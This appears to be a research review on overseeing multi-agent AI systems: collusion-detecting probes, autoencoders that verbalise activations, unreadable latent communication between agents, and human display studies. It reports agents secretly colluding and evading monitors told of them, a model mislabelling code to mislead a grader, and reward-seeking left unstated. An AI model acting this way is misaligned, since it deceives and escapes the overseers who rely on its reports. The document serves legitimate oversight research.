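To test their methods, Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench. Its training set has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients will receive a liver. Two members have secret instructions to favour the patient backed by the hospital's largest donor. They plan their approach in a private channel, then argue for that patient on medical grounds. Each scenario also has a run with four honest agents.

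The researchers trained the probes only on the 36 runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. They tried to keep the probes from relying on superficial cues by varying the wording, reusing the same names in honest runs and giving some honest agents a forceful style. As a check, they trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it did no better than chance.

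They then applied the trained probes, unchanged, to seven other kinds of task. Six involve schemes such as slipping a security flaw through code review or slanting a news story. In the seventh, two blackjack players hide messages in ordinary table talk.

Besides Peak Suspicion and Deception Split, the researchers tried three methods. One measures how similar the agents' activations are. The other two train classifiers, one on all four agents' activations, sorted by score, and one on summary figures such as the range of the scores. The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst of the five methods for each model. All four models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

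| Model | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst | Other tasks, best | Other tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The best method on blackjack reached 0.99 to 1.00 for every model, but an overseer would have to choose a method before seeing the results. With gpt-oss-20b, comparing the agents' activations scored 0.99, while Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. gpt-oss-20b also refused or failed to collude in three of the six other kinds of task, so its results outside blackjack cover only the remaining three.

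The other tasks also show that a method with a good AUROC can miss most colluding groups when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama, the best method caught only 38 percent of colluding groups at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If 100 of 100,000 conversations involved collusion, this monitor would catch about 38 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. With eight agents instead of four, running on Qwen3-32B, detection stayed near perfect on blackjack, but no method scored above 0.74 on the other tasks.

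For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the blackjack conversations from the text alone. It caught 11 of the 20 colluding games, with no false alarms, when it was given examples from the committee scenarios used to train the probes. It caught all 20 when the examples showed the same kind of hidden signalling as the blackjack games. Activations are therefore most useful when the overseer doesn't know what form the collusion will take.

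### Coordination without instructions

In NARCBench, every colluder has been told to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on a set-up by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents must accept or reject each other's work. A limit on message length prevents each agent from sending enough for the other to check its work properly, but they sometimes accept the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The classifier on sorted activations reached an AUROC of 0.73 and the similarity measure reached 0.64, but the other three methods did no better than chance.

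The agents in these rounds may not have shared any hidden aim. They mentioned colluding in only two of the 229 rounds when they explained or reflected on their verdicts, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the rest may reflect poor judgement. If so, a low score from a collusion probe would be correct.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested their own probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, and it scored 0.50. A simple classifier that looked only at which words occurred scored 0.89, because the agents in those episodes discussed the collusion openly. The two studies used different runs, which may explain why Shi and colleagues found almost no open collusion while Mohsin and Rahman found plenty. In both studies, probes trained on agents told to collude did not reliably flag agents that colluded without being told to.

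### Told to collude, or decided to?

Mohsin and Rahman suspected that even the near-perfect scores had a simpler explanation. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could separate the two perfectly by detecting the instruction. Suppose B and C both receive a message telling them to hide the faulty release, and B agrees but C refuses. An overseer who relied on such a probe would wrongly suspect C as well as B.

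Their benchmark, published in November 2026, reuses the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents, in which anywhere from one agent to all but one collude. Its main addition is a set of refusers, agents that receive the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence stating that they have decided not to take part. Other agents coordinate in private for honest reasons, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting a private conversation. The researchers always test a probe on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data.

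The probe recipe from Rose and colleagues did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88 percent of colluders, 85 percent of refusers and 76 percent of honest coordinators.

They then trained a stronger probe, with refusers and honest coordinators among the negative examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and recorded the activations again for the same replies, the AUROC fell to 0.61. On the code-review task and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The fact that the probe wasn't trained on shortened contexts may explain some of the drop but not all of it, because a probe trained in a different way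 kept more of its accuracy after the same cut.

A comparison that leaves the context intact supports the same conclusion. In some runs the colluders received their instruction but neither agreed to the scheme in private nor voted for it. The stronger probe still flagged 59 percent of these runs, compared with 90 percent of the runs in which the colluders acted and 5 percent of those with refusers. The flag rate therefore depends partly on what the agents do, but the probe often flags runs in which they have not acted on the instruction.

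Scoring a conversation after the vote can also inflate the results, because the outcome is already in the record. A rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option, without access to the model, scored 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. Language models that judged the text scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. An overseer who wants to prevent the decision needs the figures from before the vote.

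Mohsin and Rahman compared probes with a text monitor, a classifier that knew which option every agent had supported in each public round. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5 percent of attempts, while the stronger probe caught 86 percent. The classifier missed so many because the public messages contained little evidence, not because it read them badly. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Most of these silent attempts failed, but an overseer would still want to know about them.

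The gap would be smaller if the overseer could read more of the agents' prompts and messages. In the Fermat project, every prompt and message passed through a gateway, so an overseer could have found an instruction to collude by reading them, without a probe. A probe that detects instructions is more useful when an attacker has hidden an instruction in material that nobody is checking.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested a version of the maximised ratio. It picks out the agents whose own ratio is above one, as B's and C's were in the example, so it doesn't have to try every subgroup. It caught 85 percent of attempts, compared with 86 percent for the single highest score, so combining the agents' scores did not improve detection here. Its main advantage is that it lists the suspected agents. On average, the agents that were both on the list and in the colluding group made up 92 percent of those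 that were in either. But the probe responds mostly to the instruction, so the list mainly shows which agents received the instruction.

### What is left without the instruction

To test whether activations contain the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction but told them that following it was optional. Of these agents, 1,802 joined the scheme and 560 refused. They all had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate joiners from refusers could not rely on the instruction to tell them apart.

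They also removed the instruction to collude. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of colluders that had acted, without the instructions those colluders had received, and another copy on the replies of honest coordinators. Both copies then got the same honest prompt on ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents with the collusive training voted for the target option 96 percent of the time, and those with the honest training never did.

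| Comparison (AUROC) | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents with collusive and honest training, no instruction | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The 0.73 suggests that activations contain some information about the decision, but the probe isn't accurate enough to use as an alarm. With the full context and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, its best version caught 45 percent of attempts. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, so it seems to respond more to private agreement than to bad intentions. Training it on more examples did not help.

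The 0.995 is more encouraging because the probe responded to an aim that appeared in no prompt. The result held for messages written before any of the colluders had argued for the target in public. However, at the threshold set on the original benchmark, the probe also flagged 21 to 28 percent of the groups without the collusive training. The probe trained on free choices flagged none of those groups, but it flagged only 14 percent of the groups with the training. In both cases, the overseer would have to reset the threshold using honest groups like those it monitors.

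Mohsin and Rahman think that the probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. They base this partly on experiments that changed the activations. Erasing the probe's direction while colluders were writing reduced successful collusion from 41 to 26 percent of attempts, while erasing a random direction did not reduce it. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The direction therefore seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough to cause it. In the test with trained-in goals, the probes may have responded to something else about the colluders' replies, such as their tone.

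Agents might also learn to avoid detection. When the researchers told agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the probe's recall fell from 87 to 71 percent at an unchanged threshold. It fell to 55 percent when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. The researchers did not test agents trained to defeat the probe.

### Turning activations into text

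A probe tests for one thing, which its designers have to choose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that describes an activation in ordinary language. One language model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

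Both start as copies of the model under study (the reconstructor keeps only its earlier layers). The researchers first train them on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and then train them together to reduce the reconstruction error. They measure success as

1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activation / variance of the original activations)

A value of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The systems in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions capture much but not all of the information in the activations.

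Nothing in this training rewards a description for being true or readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. The researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. False details are a bigger problem. When a model read a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But these claims were checked against the text the model had read, and nobody can check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way.

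Researchers can instead edit a description of a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt said even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to convert both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, as expected if the descriptions had captured a belief that was driving its choice.

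The method can also reveal a model's unstated suspicions. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe the model's real belief, so they checked whether the frequency of such descriptions changed as expected. These descriptions appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

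The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote freely about their false belief in a scorer, but a future group might act on such a belief without mentioning it. An audit of Claude Mythos Preview examined a case in which the model used a macro against instructions and then labelled its code as free of macros. According to descriptions of the model's internal activations, the label was meant to mislead a grader, which the model never mentioned.

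### From one agent to a whole group

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply their method to individual models. To use it on the outage team, an overseer would need access to every agent's activations and an autoencoder trained separately for each model in the team. The overseer would then have to read the agents at comparable moments, such as just before each one acts, keep the claims that recur, and work out which claims from different agents mean the same thing.

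In the tests for unspoken suspicion, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. Doing the same for the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem would produce half a million descriptions. Another model would have to summarise them, and could omit or distort important details. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which picks out concepts from a model's middle layers with a single linear map per layer. A similar tool could screen all the agents first, so that only those that stand out would need full descriptions.

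Errors in the descriptions could also look like agreement. If A, B and C run on the same model, one verbalizer describes all three. Suppose it tends to write "the database has crashed" whenever an agent is thinking about failed logins. When all three are thinking about failed logins, the overseer will see the same false belief attributed to each and may take this as confirmation, although the match comes from the verbalizer's mistake. Checking a few of the agents with a different method would help.

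Rose and colleagues, like Mohsin and Rahman, look for one kind of shared aim, a secret scheme to cause harm. They do not measure what the agents jointly believe about the world, but their controls show how to design a test that would. Suppose agent A writes "the database has crashed" in the incident file, and everyone reads it. A probe trained to distinguish agents that had read the line from agents that had not would probably detect only who had opened the file. To detect belief, the researchers would need agents that read the line and rejected it, ideally with the same prompt as those that accepted it. They would also need to check whether the probe's score predicts what an agent does next, such as restarting the database.

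Even a perfect reading of every agent's activations would miss an intention that no agent holds, such as the repair plan that existed only in the website agents' shared task list. The activations would contain three separate tasks, and an overseer would have to combine them with the order in which the agents carried them out to see the repair. The task list already contains most of that information.

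## What becomes readable when agents exchange internal states instead of words?

In latent communication, one agent passes its activations, the numerical states inside the model, directly into another agent's computation without first turning them into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 works that do this in various ways. An overseer who intercepts such a message sees numbers instead of sentences.

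### How one agent's state enters another

Developers want agents to exchange internal states because text is slow and leaves things out. To send a message in words, an agent must generate it token by token, and the recipient must then process every token again. Liu estimates that one token conveys at most about 17 bits, while the internal state behind it can hold more than 40,000. That larger figure is a capacity, so the useful content may be far smaller. But the state can include the alternatives an agent considered and how sure it was, which the chosen word omits.

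Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, present LatentMAS, in which only the last agent writes anything. It relies on the key-value cache, a language model's working memory. For every token the model has processed, each layer stores a key, which later tokens use to judge whether that token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. In one arrangement, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

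1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it takes the activation from its last layer, multiplies it by a small matrix so that it resembles a normal input, and processes the result as if it were the next token. It repeats this many times, and 40 to 80 repetitions work best.
3. Software copies the planner's whole cache and puts it in front of the critic's. The critic continues as though it had already processed everything the planner did.
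4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer in ordinary text.

LatentMAS needs no extra training. Across nine benchmarks, four agents using it were on average 14.6 percent more accurate than a single model, but only 2.8 percent more accurate than the same agents exchanging text. The gains in efficiency were much larger, with 71 percent fewer output tokens and answers four times as fast. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, agents running Qwen3-8B used about 38,600 tokens with text and 9,000 with LatentMAS, and they solved one more problem with LatentMAS.

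*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, which sends last-layer activations instead of a cache and trains the receiver to use them. Shortening a message to eight activations cut the time needed to produce it from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds. In simulated household tasks, an agent succeeded 70 percent of the time when it received full-length latent plans and 64 percent when it received written ones.

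### What disappears from the record

If the outage team used LatentMAS, C could learn about the dead address from B's cache, and no line in the incident file would mention it. The overseer could still log that B sent something to C at 14:12 and that C then undid the release, but would have no text to search for the address, sort by topic or trace to a source. The overseer would also have no written reasoning to read, because agents in LatentMAS think without words too.

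*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes readability by bystanders as one benefit of a shared language. METR's investigators relied on it when they read the Hugging Face agents' messages, which the agents had not written for them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that latent messages complicate monitoring and failure analysis. According to *LCGuard* (2026), safety mechanisms for groups of agents usually check outputs and tool actions, so they do not limit what agents pass to one another in latent messages.

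### Tests for a code nobody can read

Researchers had met unreadable messages before, in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful behaviour. In a typical experiment, a speaker sees an object and sends symbols that have no meaning at first. A listener tries to pick out the object from several candidates, and both agents get a reward if it chooses correctly. After enough rounds the pair shares a code, but there is no dictionary for it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) traces this game to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a signal gets its meaning only from the convention the pair shares.

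Success in the game doesn't show which part of a message mattered, so researchers developed separate tests. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) adapts the three below to language models, crediting the first two to Lowe and colleagues (2019) and the third to Jaques and colleagues (2019).

| Test | What it asks | Example from the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | Does the message depend on what the sender knows? | B's message differs according to whether the address answers |
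| Positive listening | Does the message change what the receiver does? | C acts differently with B's message than without it |
| Causal influence | Would a different message have changed what the receiver does? | C acts differently if software swaps in B's message from another incident |

Zhang and Emu measure signalling as I(M; X), the mutual information between the message M and something about the sender, X. For the other two tests, they compare the receiver's predictions P under different messages, where D measures how far apart two sets of predictions are:

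listening = average of D(P with the real message, P with no message)

causal influence = average of D(P with the real message, P with a message from another problem)

A channel can pass one test and fail another. If B sends a perfectly informative message and C ignores it, B is signalling but C isn't listening. If C undoes the latest release whenever it receives any message, even one about last week's incident, C is listening, but its response doesn't depend on what the message says.

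### Did the content matter?

In July 2026, Zhang and Emu applied such swaps to LatentMAS. They ran each problem with the real message, with no message, and with messages the same sender had produced for other problems. This splits the total effect on accuracy into two parts. The part that remains when the message is about the wrong problem comes from the presence of a message, and the rest depends on the content produced for the problem at hand. The table gives both parts in rounded percentage points.

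| Benchmark and model | Total effect | Presence of a message | Specific content |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Science questions, Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| Science questions, Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Harder mathematics, Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Harder mathematics, Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

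In the first row, the channel's total effect is close to zero because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. In the last row, about four fifths of a ten-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The benefit of specific content was clearly above zero for the smaller model in both kinds of mathematics, but was not clearly above zero for the larger model in any test.

Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver generated itself, using the same amount of computation. On school mathematics with the smaller model, this worked about as well as the sender's message, so the specific content was useful but didn't have to come from another agent. Each row is based on only 40 to 100 problems, so the exact split could easily change with more data.

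A larger audit, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), explains much of this pattern. It separated problems the receiver can solve alone from problems it can't. For the second kind, the sender got a newly invented list that matched four names with four code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The receiver saw only the question and the sender's cache.

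With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache from a list that could not be used to answer the question, it got about 24 percent right, roughly the same as guessing among four options. With a cache from another question's list, its accuracy fell to 11 percent because it usually gave the answer that fitted the wrong list.

On ordinary benchmarks, the same swap made almost no difference. Accuracy on school mathematics was 93.7 percent both with the right cache and with another problem's. On medical questions, setting every number in the cache to zero lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. For all three Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues ruled out an effect of the cache's content as large as the 2.8-point advantage over text that Zou and colleagues reported.

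In the outage, each agent has facts that the others lack, as in Cheng and colleagues' second kind of problem. The overseer most needs to read latent messages in cases like this, even though the benchmark results might suggest that it can ignore them. But the messages matter only if the channel transfers those facts. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with two other systems. KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, improved accuracy by about nine points over a mismatched cache, but C2C, which translates one model's cache for a different model, showed no detectable transfer of the private facts.

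### Swapping a fact inside the sender

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, October 2026) extended these tests to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and revise it over several passes instead of writing from left to right. While both agents are still revising, one sends four lists of 128 numbers to the other. The researchers trained small modules to write and read these messages and left the models unchanged.

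In the first task, the agents hold different links in a chain of facts. In the second, one agent knows which of ten codes it needs and the other has the table of codes, so they have to exchange a question and an answer. The third splits the evidence for real science questions between two agents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another problem | Single late exchange |
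|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | not tested |
| Question and answer | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Science questions | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | 87.8 |

On the science questions, a wrong message was much worse than none, so the receiver was clearly using the content. When a fact was changed on the sender's side, but nothing the receiver saw was changed, the receiver switched to the answer that fitted the new fact in 73 percent of cases in the first task and in every case in the second.

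An overseer can use the same technique to test a guess about an unreadable message. If the overseer thinks B told C about the dead address, it can give a copy of B network data in which the address responds. If C then leaves the release alone, the guess was probably right. The overseer doesn't need to translate the message, but does have to think of the right fact to change.

On the science questions, where each agent could make sense of its own evidence first, one late exchange worked better than four earlier ones. A late exchange failed on the question-and-answer task because the second agent did not learn in time which code to look up. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the message modules separately for each task, and early attempts to reuse them on different tasks brought no detectable benefit. A decoder built for one such channel may therefore not work on another.

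### Turning latent messages back into text

In LatentMAS's debug mode, each agent writes a text from the same context as its latent message but passes only the latent message to the next agent. Zou and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand. The text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong.

This shows that the texts can help locate mistakes, but it is weak evidence that they match the messages, because an easy problem will tend to produce a correct text and a correct message even if the two follow different reasoning. In one published example, the planner's text includes working out the cost of a doll, but the doll is missing when the critic copies out the plan it received in latent form. Either the critic misread the message or the planner's text did not match it.

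*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) decodes the wordless reasoning of single models. It compares each latent step with the model's vocabulary and lists the ten closest tokens. One problem asks how long someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Successive steps gave 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer.

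When the models answered arithmetic problems correctly, this method recovered a complete known solution in 65 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model. An overseer won't have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also proposed possible steps and tested them by changing the numbers in the prompt. If a step encodes 3 × 10, changing the 10 to 12 should change the 30 to 36. They found a solution that passed this check for most correct answers, but only for a minority of wrong ones, where an overseer most needs an explanation. The models were also small, and their developers had trained them on written solutions, which may have made their latent steps unusually easy to read.

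Decoders that produce full sentences are harder to check. Denamganaï proves that when an autoencoder describes activations in words, accurate reconstruction of the activations can't show that the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "database" and "network", and the reconstructor swaps them back. The rebuilt activations are as good as before, but when the network fails, an overseer who relies on the text will restart a healthy database.

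Denamganaï then tested whether such descriptions help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. The score is 0 percent if the evidence is no more useful than shuffled evidence, and 100 percent if the reader always ranks the true account first. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12 percent for one monitored model and about 25 percent for another. Given the transcripts, it scored between 92 and 100 percent. The descriptions usually identified the right conversation but lost the details that distinguished the true account from the false ones. For example, an overseer might learn that B's message was about the network but not whether the address responded.

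An overseer may not need a decoder if the receiver can already use the message. The overseer could save B's cache, give it to a copy of C and ask, "Did the address answer?" The perfect score in Cheng and colleagues' test shows that a model can answer specific questions about facts that exist only in another agent's cache. The missing doll suggests that asking it to repeat the whole message is less reliable. The overseer would also have to check that the copy is using the cache rather than guessing, for example by asking the same question with a cache from another incident.

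### Should agents keep talking in words?

The case for latent channels is strongest when agents work closely together on one task and speed matters. Software already does most of the reading in large groups of agents, so a decoder would just be one more program. Caches may preserve more evidence than text does, since B's cache covers everything B processed and not just what it reported. *LCGuard* warns that an attacker could train a decoder to reconstruct an agent's private inputs from shared caches, and an overseer could presumably do the same.

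A person who doubts a summary of text messages can check the originals, as participants in the DiLLS study did with the raw log. The original of a decoded latent message is a block of numbers, so an overseer who doubts the decoding can only rerun the agents or try another decoder. Language also works between agents from different companies, while latent messages require compatible models or a trained translator. Liu recommends language wherever people need to oversee or interpret the exchange.

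Some designs combine the two. In Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, each message has six latent vectors for the reasoning and a short text for the conclusion. The researchers trained agents on the same data to use text, latent vectors or both, and had groups of three debate questions from eight benchmarks:

| Messages | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4 percent | 505 |
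| Both | 57.8 percent | 72 |
| Mostly latent | 56.2 percent | 57 |

Agents without this training used about 1,250 tokens per question when they wrote in ordinary language, so training alone removed more than half of the text and kept the exchange readable. The combined design then removed most of the remaining text with little loss of accuracy, although the model was very small, with about a billion parameters.

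*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes a similar proposal to attach a visible text commitment to every latent message wherever oversight is required. The text helps only if it contains what the overseer needs. In HyLaT's format, B might write "the address is wrong" and leave its evidence in the latent part. The overseer then could not tell whether other agents that reached the same conclusion had separate sources.

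The text and the latent vectors could also conflict. An overseer can test for this by keeping B's sentence and replacing its latent vectors with ones from another incident. If C still undoes the release, the sentence was probably enough to explain its decision. If C does something else, the unreadable vectors were influencing it.

Cheng and colleagues found that when the receiver could solve the problem alone, another problem's cache worked about as well as the right one. This suggests that leaving such messages unreadable hides little that affects the answer. But when the receiver needs a fact that only the sender has, the sender should also have to write down that fact and its source. In the outage, B would add one line to the incident file, "western servers send login requests to a dead address (network data, 14:08)", which takes a few dozen tokens.

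## How much of a group's state can a person take in and use?

Even if every agent writes down its facts and sources, an overseer still has to take them in and decide what to do. How much a person can take in depends heavily on how the information is shown. Most experiments on this question use robot swarms, large groups of simple robots whose joint behaviour arises from how each robot reacts to its neighbours. In these studies the overseer, usually called the operator, also steers the robots.

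### Measuring what an operator knows

Researchers use the term situation awareness for what an operator knows. Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. In the outage, an overseer might perceive that logins fail only in the west, understand that the servers are sending requests to the wrong address, and predict that new servers there will fail too.

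Researchers usually measure how much a person has taken in by pausing the task, hiding the screen and asking questions with known answers. A simpler method is to ask people afterwards how aware they felt. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) used both. Its 31 participants used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target and stay out of hazardous areas. Each participant did three five-minute tasks and then repeated them. Each task was paused twice, and participants answered 14 questions at each pause.

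In the repeated tasks, participants who answered more questions correctly tended to finish with their robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and distance was −0.61). Self-rated awareness had no significant correlation with distance. Its correlation with score was −0.51, which would mean that people who knew more felt less aware. The paper describes the opposite relationship, so either the sign or the description is wrong. Either way, an overseer's feeling of being well informed is poor evidence that a display works.

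The link with performance was about equally strong for perceiving and predicting, and weaker for understanding (−0.32). The researchers focused on the repeated tasks partly because those tasks showed more significant correlations, so these figures may overstate the link. Success may also partly cause awareness, since a swarm that has gathered at its target is easier to describe. But awareness does not guarantee success. Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a study of pilots in which a new fighter aircraft improved awareness but mission results stayed disappointing, partly because the pilots had not yet adapted their tactics.

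### Every robot, or the group as a whole?

In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of showing a very large group. Each participant supervised four collectives of 200 simulated drones. Each collective had to choose the best of several sites within 500 metres, move there, and then choose again from its new position. The drones scouted sites and recruited one another to the ones they favoured, much as honeybees choose a nest. The participant could get ten undecided drones to back a site, make a collective drop a site, or order a collective to move to a site once 30 percent of its drones supported it.

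One display showed all 800 drones as dots, coloured according to whether they were undecided, favoured a site or had committed to one. The other had one icon for each collective, with four squares that grew brighter as more drones entered each stage of the decision. It also showed each site's value and how much support it had. About once a minute, without stopping the task, the researchers asked a question, such as which collectives were investigating a certain site or whether support for it would fall.

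| Type of question | Correct with every drone shown | Correct with collective icons |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | 59 percent | 92 percent |
| Understanding | 72 percent | 88 percent |
| Predicting | 65 percent | 90 percent |
| All | 65 percent | 90 percent |

People who were better at mentally rotating shapes gave slightly more correct answers with the dots, but this skill made no detectable difference with the icons.

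However, participants rated the icons as more mentally demanding than the dots, at 23.6 compared with 19.3 on a scale that goes up to about 33. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that working out what a collective is doing may take more effort when people can't watch its behaviour emerge. People using the icons also kept more information windows open, so removing 800 dots didn't make the screen emptier. Better answers did not clearly lead to better choices. The chosen sites averaged 92 points with the icons and 90 with the dots, not a significant difference.

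The two displays were also tested in separate experiments at different universities, and the analysis included 28 participants from each, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Earlier studies disagree about which kind of display is better. Roundtree and colleagues cite one in which summary displays did worse when people had to guide a swarm to one place while avoiding others, and two in which summary displays did as well or better at other tasks. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), Roundtree, Cody and colleagues then combined the two displays with two decision-making methods. The drones could reach agreement by themselves under one method but needed the operator to bring it about under the other. No combination was best on every measure.

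This experiment is the closest of the swarm experiments to a group of language-model agents, because the operators had to track a decision rather than a shape. A site gaining support is somewhat like a diagnosis that more and more agents accept.

### Predicting from a summary

Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, tested how much detail people need to predict what a swarm will do. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, gives the full results. For 30 seconds at a time, 26 participants watched 256 simulated robots gather, flock or disperse, and drew the area they expected the swarm to cover at the end. The score was

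overlap = area in both shapes / area in either shape

where the shapes are the drawn area and the area the robots actually covered. If each covers 60 square metres and they share 40, the score is 40/80, or 50 percent.

The participants used four displays. The first showed every robot. The second showed only the swarm's centre, an ellipse around the whole swarm and a smaller ellipse around its middle half. The other two showed a few robots called leaders, chosen from the swarm's edge in one display and from throughout the swarm in the other.

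| Display | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Every robot | 50.5 percent |
| Centre and ellipses | 51.2 percent |
| Leaders throughout the swarm | 46.9 percent |
| Leaders at the edge | 45.5 percent |

The centre and ellipses worked as well as the full display, although they take only 34 numbers to transmit, compared with 512 for the positions of all the robots. Yet most participants ranked the full display first, with the ellipses a distant second. In another experiment, 21 people steered a flock around obstacles to a goal. They took longest when they could see only the leaders at the edge, and their times with the other three displays did not differ significantly.

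So a good summary of the whole group can be better than an exact view of a few members. This gives an overseer of language-model agents a reason to be wary of following only the lead agent or the ones that write most. But the analogy is limited because these tasks were about position and shape. Walker thinks leaders might be more useful for showing whether a swarm has agreed on a direction.

People can also see patterns in a group's behaviour that aren't there. Walker showed 72 participants videos of 2,048 robots, some of which moved at random while the rest gathered, flocked or dispersed. On average, people could still recognise the behaviour when 85 percent of the robots were moving at random. When all the robots moved at random, participants gave the right answer less often than for any of the three real behaviours. Only six of the 24 videos showed purely random movement, so participants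 may have expected a pattern. An overseer who expects AI agents to have a plan could similarly see one in unrelated actions.

### Preferred displays and useful displays

The preference for more information also appeared in an experiment with real robots. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 18 participants work in pairs, each pair using nine robots to move six objects to a goal within eight minutes. The participants saw the robots through a tablet's camera, and the app added information in one of four modes:

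- None: participants could give commands but received no information from the app.
- Central: labels and arrows on the robots in view showed their tasks and directions, and the other person's commands appeared there too.
- Peripheral: panels at the edge of the screen covered all the robots and objects, with a log of the other person's last three commands.
- Mixed: the app showed both.

Participants preferred the mixed mode, which scored 72 points in a ranking based on their preferences, compared with 46 for central and 45 for peripheral. It also gave them the best sense of what their partner was doing and intended. But they found the robots' own status clearer in either of the simpler modes, and the mixed mode tended to make the situation feel more complex. Participants were least frustrated with the peripheral panels, which they could ignore until they needed them.

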